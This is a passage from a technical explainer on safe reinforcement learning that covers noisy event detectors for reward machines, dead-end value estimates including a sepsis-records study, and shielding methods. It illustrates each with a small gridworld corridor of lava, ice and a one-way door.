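| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solved at all levels | failed even without noise | made no progress |

ISA failed on the last task without noise because it received too many conflicting examples at once and ran out of time.

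These results provide little evidence about false rejections. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required events, such as coffee, were noisy, and the decoration detector was perfect. The curves also show average returns and don't count broken decorations.

Two smaller experiments on the coffee task did include a noisy decoration detector. In one, the sensors for coffee, the office and decorations were all noisy, and Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The handwritten machine has a direct edge from $u_0$ to the accepting state $u_A$ for offices where the coffee machine and the delivery point share a cell. At each step, a little belief moved along this edge and accumulated in $u_A$, as it does in the rejecting state, until it ended the episode too early. The learned machines slowed this accumulation.

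In the other experiment, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events detected and is 1 for a perfect detector. The decoration classifier was the worst of the eight, with an average of 0.59, compared with 0.94 for coffee. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handwritten machine, but both ended with suboptimal policies, so a good machine doesn't make up for a poor detector.

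The method also works less well with noisier sensors and longer tasks. In 2024, Parać and colleagues made all three sensors noisy in the coffee task. At a confidence of 0.5, which for the coffee sensor above means being right on 98% of steps, the runs didn't finish within 24 hours. The team concluded that reliable use needs a confidence of at least about 0.75. In 2026, with a sensor confidence of 0.8, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. The chance of recording a successful trace without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task. On the four-place task, the share of time spent learning machines rose from about 0.2% without noise to 27% at a confidence of 0.8.

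Simple thresholds worked only when the designer chose the right value. Alarms with a confidence of 0.8 passed a threshold of 0.7, which gave good results, but a threshold of 0.9 filtered out every alarm and the agent learned nothing.

### Remembering what each place contains

If the floor plan stays the same, the agent can check a doubtful reading by looking again. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), the agent stores a belief for each location and updates it with every new measurement. If the 95% detector gives an alarm for a cell with a 1% prior probability of containing a decoration, that probability rises to 16%. A second independent alarm raises it to 78%, and a third to 99%. The sensor model also covers locations at a distance, so the agent may be able to identify a hazard before stepping on it.

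The method then converts beliefs to ordinary labels with a threshold of 0.5 and learns a reward machine from them. Early labeling mistakes can make it impossible to learn one. In one example, the agent walks from the coffee to the office without hitting an obstacle and earns a reward of 1. Its current labels wrongly place an obstacle in the coffee's cell, so the machine enters its failure state and predicts 0. The labels also place a second office next to the real one. If the agent bumps into a wall at the false office instead of moving on to the real one, it produces the same labels but earns nothing, so no machine that reads these labels can predict both rewards.

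Verginis and colleagues prove that their method eventually learns an equivalent machine and a policy that completes the task. The proof requires sufficiently long episodes and labels that, after some finite time, are more likely to be right than wrong. In their experiments, the method also learned faster than a version that didn't update its beliefs. But it assumes that each location always has the same label. Parać and colleagues point out that this makes the method unusable when the layout changes between episodes, as it does in their own tests.

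### Machines that read observations directly

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace the labelling function with conditions on the raw observation at each edge, such as "$x$ is at least 2 and less than 3". The designer can supply the conditions, or a constraint solver can work out the numbers in them from past episodes while it looks for a machine with as few states as possible. Krug and Neider report the same results as existing reward machine methods.

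This removes the need to build a detector, but bad measurements can still cause errors. If the agent's position reading is wrong, the condition for a decoration can hold when the agent is somewhere safe, and the machine enters the rejecting state just as it would after a false alarm. The learning method also requires the machine to reproduce every reward in its stored examples exactly, so the method can't treat a doubtful episode as noise. If two episodes contain identical readings but different rewards, no machine fits both. If the observation is only the agent's position, the conditions describe places on one floor plan, and the machine has to change when someone moves a decoration.

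The method may also never learn a rejecting state, because it revises its machine only when the machine predicts a reward incorrectly. Breaking a decoration in the coffee errand earns the same 0 as an ordinary step, so if the episode ends there, a machine without a rejecting state predicts every reward correctly. A designer who wants the machine to record the failure would have to give the failure its own reward, such as −1.

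## Dead-ends that no event marks

Even a perfect detector can only report events that have a name, and an agent can fail without causing any of them. Consider an agent that starts in cell 5 of this corridor and has to reach a goal just north of cell 4:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lava | ice | ice | floor, goal to the north | floor, start | room behind a one-way door |

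The agent can go left, right or up, or stay where it is. On ice, it slides one cell to the left whatever it does. The door between cells 5 and 6 lets the agent into the room but not out. The reward machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_A$ when the label contains the goal and to $u_R$ when it contains lava.

If the agent goes through the door, it can never reach the goal. The label in the room is {}, as on any empty floor, so the machine stays in $u_0$ until the agent runs out of steps, and the trace counts as incomplete. An agent that waited in cell 5 the whole time would leave the same trace. Learning the machine from traces doesn't help, because a valid machine can't end an incomplete trace in $u_A$ or $u_R$.

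On the ice, the machine does reject, but two steps late. An agent that steps left from cell 4 produces the labels {}, {} and {lava}. The machine rejects on the third step, although the agent could no longer avoid the lava after the first.

### Estimating the risk of each action

Fatemi and colleagues proposed a second set of value estimates, separate from the task's, to find dead-ends before failure occurs. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* developed the theory further. The agent receives a reward of −1 when it enters a terminal state with a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, including for success, with no discounting.

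Let $Q_D(s,a)$ be the optimal value of action $a$ in state $s$ under these rewards, and $V_D(s)$ the value of the best action. Every episode that ends returns either −1 or 0, so $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the probability of a bad outcome if the agent takes $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. It has three parts:

$$-Q_D = F_D + P_D + M_D$$

$P_D$ is the probability that the action leads to a dead-end, and $F_D$ is the probability that it leads immediately to a bad outcome. $M_D$ covers the remaining cases, where a good outcome is still possible from the next state but the agent reaches a bad one later by chance.

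A state is a dead-end exactly when $V_D(s) = -1$. If every trajectory from a state ends in a bad outcome, every return is −1, and so is the value. Conversely, if even the best action has a value of −1, every possible next state must be a bad outcome or have a value of −1 itself, because a single better one would raise the average. The same holds for the states after that, so no trajectory avoids a bad outcome.

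The proof requires undiscounted returns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a dead-end where failure occurs on the tenth step would have a value of about −0.39, the same as a state with a 39% risk of immediate failure and no other danger.

In the corridor, cells 2 and 3 have a value of −1 and cells 4 and 5 a value of 0, but the agent has to fall into the lava to learn this. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each update replaces the old estimate. The value of cell 2 stays at 0 until the agent has tried all four actions there, which takes four falls. Cell 3 takes another four, and a ninth fall lowers the estimate for stepping left from cell 4. If the agent stored its steps and replayed them, four falls could be enough.

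Starting all estimates at −1 would avoid these accidents, but then every untried action looks fatal, including the way to the goal.

### A limit on risky actions

Fatemi and colleagues use the values to restrict how the agent explores. Their condition, called security, states that if an action leads to a dead-end or an immediate bad outcome with probability at least $\lambda$, the policy may choose it with probability at most $1-\lambda$:

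$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s,a) \le 1 - \lambda$$

The agent doesn't know $P_D$ or $F_D$, but $Q_D$ is enough. Since $M_D$ can't be negative, $-Q_D \ge P_D + F_D \ge \lambda$, and therefore $1 + Q_D \le 1 - \lambda$. A policy meets the condition for every $\lambda$ if it obeys

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

In a three-state example, an agent on a dry floor can take a long, safe route to the goal or a shortcut over a wet patch beside some ice. An agent that gets onto the ice always ends up in lava.

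| State | Action | What happens | $Q_D$ | Cap on $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | any | always ends in lava | −1 | 0 |
| Wet patch | walk slowly | 90% goal, 10% ice | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wet patch | run | 60% goal, 40% ice | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dry floor | long way | goal | 0 | 1 |
| Dry floor | shortcut | 80% wet patch, 20% ice | −0.28 | 0.72 |

The last value is $-(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1)$, which assumes that the agent walks slowly once it is on the wet patch.

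The caps are weak when risks are moderate. An agent that chooses at random between its two actions on the dry floor and on the wet patch takes each with probability 0.5, which is within every cap in those states, yet it ends up in lava in 20% of episodes. On the ice, all the caps are 0, so no policy can obey them, but this doesn't matter because the agent can no longer avoid the lava.

In a deterministic environment, every $Q_D$ is either 0 or −1, and the cap removes exactly the fatal actions. In the four CraftWorld rooms, where the lava never moves, at most 16 combinations of cell and direction lead into it. After a few dozen accidents, a random walk with learned caps might therefore rarely fall in. Fatemi and colleagues designed the method for environments with many dead-ends and a distant reward, a difficulty they call the bridge effect. They tested a capped random walk in two sets of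 experiments, including one on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

### Why the door still looks safe

These values don't detect the one-way door. Nothing bad happens in the room, so the return there is 0, $Q_D$ for going through the door is 0, and the cap is 1. The theory in *Medical Dead-ends* excludes such rooms by assuming that the agent can reach some terminal state from every state.

A designer could count running out of time as a bad outcome. This fits the definition of Fatemi and colleagues, who call a terminal state undesired if it prevents the agent from earning the maximum return. The room then has a value of −1, but cell 5 also has that value when the agent has one step left, because the goal is two steps away. The agent's state would need to include the remaining time, or the estimates would mix early visits to a cell with late ones.

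*Medical Dead-ends* uses a second value, $V_R$, with a reward of 1 for a good outcome and 0 for everything else, again without discounting. $V_R(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching the goal from $s$, which Kolobov and colleagues use to define dead-ends. $V_R$ is 0 in the room and 1 in cells 4 and 5.

However, an estimate of 0 may only mean that the agent hasn't found the goal yet. Starting the estimates at 1 doesn't solve this. In the room, the target for each update is the value of the next state, which is also 1, so the estimate never falls. A discount factor slightly below 1 would let it fall, but the estimates would no longer be exact probabilities.

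For a task with several stages, the agent has to learn either value on product states, for the same reason as with the storeroom.

### Dead-ends in patient records

*Medical Dead-ends* applied both values to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements in four-hour steps. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

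One neural network summarised each patient's history as a state, and two others estimated $Q_D$ and $Q_R$. The study trained the networks on 75% of the patients and evaluated them on a separate 20% (2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors). It red-flagged a state or treatment if $Q_D$ was below −0.25 and $Q_R$ below 0.75. For states, it used the median estimate over all treatments, because the estimate for the best treatment could be extremely inaccurate.

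| Hours before the end of the record | States flagged, survivors | States flagged, non-survivors | Treatments flagged, survivors | Treatments flagged, non-survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 12.2% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 14.7% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 17.8% | 0.6% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 20.1% |

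False alarms were rare. At the four-hour rates, about 62 non-survivors and 8 survivors in the whole test group would have a red flag on their state. But 78% of the patients who died had no red flag even at four hours.

The flags show that the estimates help predict who will die, but they are much weaker evidence that these patients were in dead-ends. In theory a dead-end has a value of −1, while −0.25 corresponds to a 25% risk of death. The study also chose its thresholds from histograms of the test patients, so the error rates may be too low.

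The study looked at 151 patients around their first red or yellow flag (yellow is a looser warning level). The estimates began to drop sharply four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors greatly increased fluids and vasopressors. Doctors also chose treatments with lower estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25. *Medical Dead-ends* suggests that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline.

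Retrospective data can't settle this. Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who are getting worse, and they may notice signs that the 44 measurements leave out. The networks could then attribute a decline to the drugs that were given because of it. Some deaths also followed a decision to withdraw care, so an apparent dead-end may partly reflect that decision. Since each patient received only one treatment at a time, the records can't show that every alternative would have failed.

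The study had no data from a second hospital, and no clinicians reviewed the treatments it advised against. It warns against reading a red flag as an exact dead-end or using the flags without a doctor's judgement.

### Blocking actions with a shield

An agent that learns about dead-ends from its own failures can't avoid the first ones, but a shield can keep it out of them if the designer has a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield before training from two automata. One, the safety automaton, tracks whether the agent has broken the rule, much like the rejecting part of a reward machine. The other is a simplified model of what the environment can do after each action.

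Together they form a game. The environment chooses what the agent observes, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region $W$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program starts with all states that don't break the rule. It then repeatedly removes any state where the environment can leave the agent without an action that is sure to stay in the remaining set. For the rule "never touch lava", the corridor takes three rounds:

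| Round | Cell removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | contains lava |
| 1 | 2 | every action leads to cell 1 |
| 2 | 3 | every action leads to cell 2 |
| 3 | none | the agent can stay in cells 4, 5 and 6 |

The shield blocks every action that could leave $W$, which here means only the step left from cell 4. The agent never touches the ice, even in its first episode.

Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank is another example of the same planning, with a less obvious rule. The tank must stay below 100 litres, the inflow can reach 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 6 litres can therefore flow in before the valve can close, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

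A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Many shields pick the replacement at random or by a fixed rule. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) instead simulate safe continuations and use the results to update the agent's estimates. In gridworlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

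Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

- **Two grids.** The agent had to avoid walls and either bombs or a moving opponent. Only agents without a shield received penalties for violations, and shielded agents tended to learn faster.
- **A simulated car.** The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
- **The Atari game Seaquest.** The shield prevented violations without changing the score.
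- **The water tank.** Both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the grids, the car and the tank. But the grids had exact models, and in Seaquest the shield read its inputs from the game's internal state. A program can even write the model for a simulated grid, which it can't do for a real building. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a program for Minigrid environments with lava.

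The guarantee must also hold for every possible event, however unlikely. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of slipping left whenever it is in cell 4. Cell 4 is then no longer in $W$, and the shield blocks the step from cell 5 to cell 4, which is the only way to the goal. The agent can still wait in cell 5 or go through the one-way door. Probabilistic shields avoid this by allowing a limited risk, but they can only be built if the probabilities are known.

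### Shields without an exact model

Estimating the probabilities from a few samples is dangerous. If an agent tries an action ten times and never slips, the simplest estimate of the risk is 0. But if the true risk is 10%, the agent will still get through ten tries without slipping about 35% of the time.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use an interval for each transition probability and plan for the worst value in it. For a single probability at 95% confidence, ten tries without a slip give an interval from 0 to 31%, and 100 give 0 to 3.6%. The shield's intervals are wider because the confidence level has to hold for all transitions together. The shield also tracks how much risk the agent may still take, so that many small risks can't add up to more than the limit.

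In three environments with two variants each, these shields met the required safety level. Shields based on simple estimates often missed it with few or moderate numbers of samples. The interval shields were more cautious and earned less reward with little data, and one could not be built for the slippery version of Pacman with very few samples. The safety tests were small, with 15 episodes per evaluation and three random seeds. The samples came from trying every action in every state of a simulator, including the fatal ones, and a robot without a simulator would have to take those risks itself.

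*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) collects the data during training. The designer supplies the graph of possible transitions, and the method estimates their probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Early on, the shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from an unfamiliar one, and may block large safe areas. The method therefore leaves random exploratory steps unshielded. These make up 5% of all steps, so an episode of 100 steps almost certainly contains at least one.

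Their shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and normally allows an action if the risk over those steps can stay below 5%. In one test, called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and then follows it for 100 steps. In another, called gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows the trained policies:

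| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead is no safer than one with a 6-step lookahead. Like a rejecting state that is reached too late, it reacts only after the agent has made the decisive choice.

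Other methods learn the long-term risk directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a whole option will finish safely, using only safety signals for single steps. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a step-by-step shield, and the agent did the task equally well. The call options in LHRM have no such estimate because they learn only from successful runs.

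*ProSh* (2025) also works without a model and enforces safety during training, but its guarantee depends on how accurate its learned risk estimate is. The estimate is likely to be least accurate early in training, and the paper suggests a safety margin that adapts to the estimate's accuracy. The paper's theoretical results cover only deterministic environments.

### Safe while learning and safe afterwards

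An agent trained with a shield can be dangerous once the shield is removed. Suppose the agent in cell 4 keeps choosing left and a post-posed shield replaces left with up. If the agent credits the reward to left, it learns that left leads to the goal, and without the shield it walks onto the ice. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the agent for each blocked choice, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids such choices. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

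Removing a pre-emptive shield can be just as dangerous. The agent has never tried stepping left from cell 4, so its estimate for that step is still the initial value. If that value is 2, as in the office experiments, it is higher than the estimate of 1 for reaching the goal, and the agent steps onto the ice at the first opportunity.

Ordinary Q-learning eventually learns a safe policy in the corridor, because the goal is worth 0.9 from cell 5 and the room is worth 0. Before that, the agent will have fallen into the lava and locked itself in the room many times. The one-way door is therefore mainly a danger during training for such a learner, but it can remain a danger afterwards for methods that consider only the current subgoal, as with the storeroom and the ring of C cells.

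| Approach | What it needs | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting state with a penalty | a label for the failure | the agent fails until it has learned | safe if the penalty is large enough and learning succeeds |
| Dead-end values | a signal for bad outcomes, and examples of them | no protection at first | limits risky actions but may still allow them |
| Shield from a safety game | a model that covers everything the environment can do | no violations | no violations while the shield is on |
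| Shield from probability intervals | many samples of every action in every state | risk below a set limit, with a stated confidence | the same, while the shield is on |
| Adaptive shield | the graph of possible transitions | protects all but the random steps | usually safer than no shield, but without a guarantee by default |
| Shield from a learned risk estimate | an accurate estimate | as reliable as the estimate | as reliable as the estimate |

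### A shield against lava allows the one-way door

Cell 6 is in the winning region for "never touch lava", since an agent locked in the room will never touch any. The shield therefore lets the agent through the door. Suppose the agent chooses at random among the actions it is allowed and has plenty of time:

| | Reaches the goal | Falls into lava | Gets locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 20% | 20% | 60% |
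| Shield against lava | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The shield prevents all violations and helps the agent reach the goal more often. But the agent also gets locked in more often, because some episodes that would have ended in lava now end in the room. Counting only violations would miss this increase.

The designer can give the door its own proposition and forbid it, but must know about the door first. A more general rule is "reach the goal within 50 steps". This is also a safety rule, because any violation is known by step 50, and the safety automaton can enforce it by counting steps. No path leads from the room to the goal, so cell 6 is no longer in the winning region and the shield blocks the door. When few steps remain, the shield also steers the agent to the goal. In cell 5 with two steps remaining, it allows only a move to the left.

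This requires a model that includes both the goal and the door, and a program with such a model could plan the whole route itself. If the model wrongly treats the door as an ordinary one, the shield lets the agent through. The agent then tries to leave and stays where it is, which is impossible under the model. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so the shield blocks nothing from then on.
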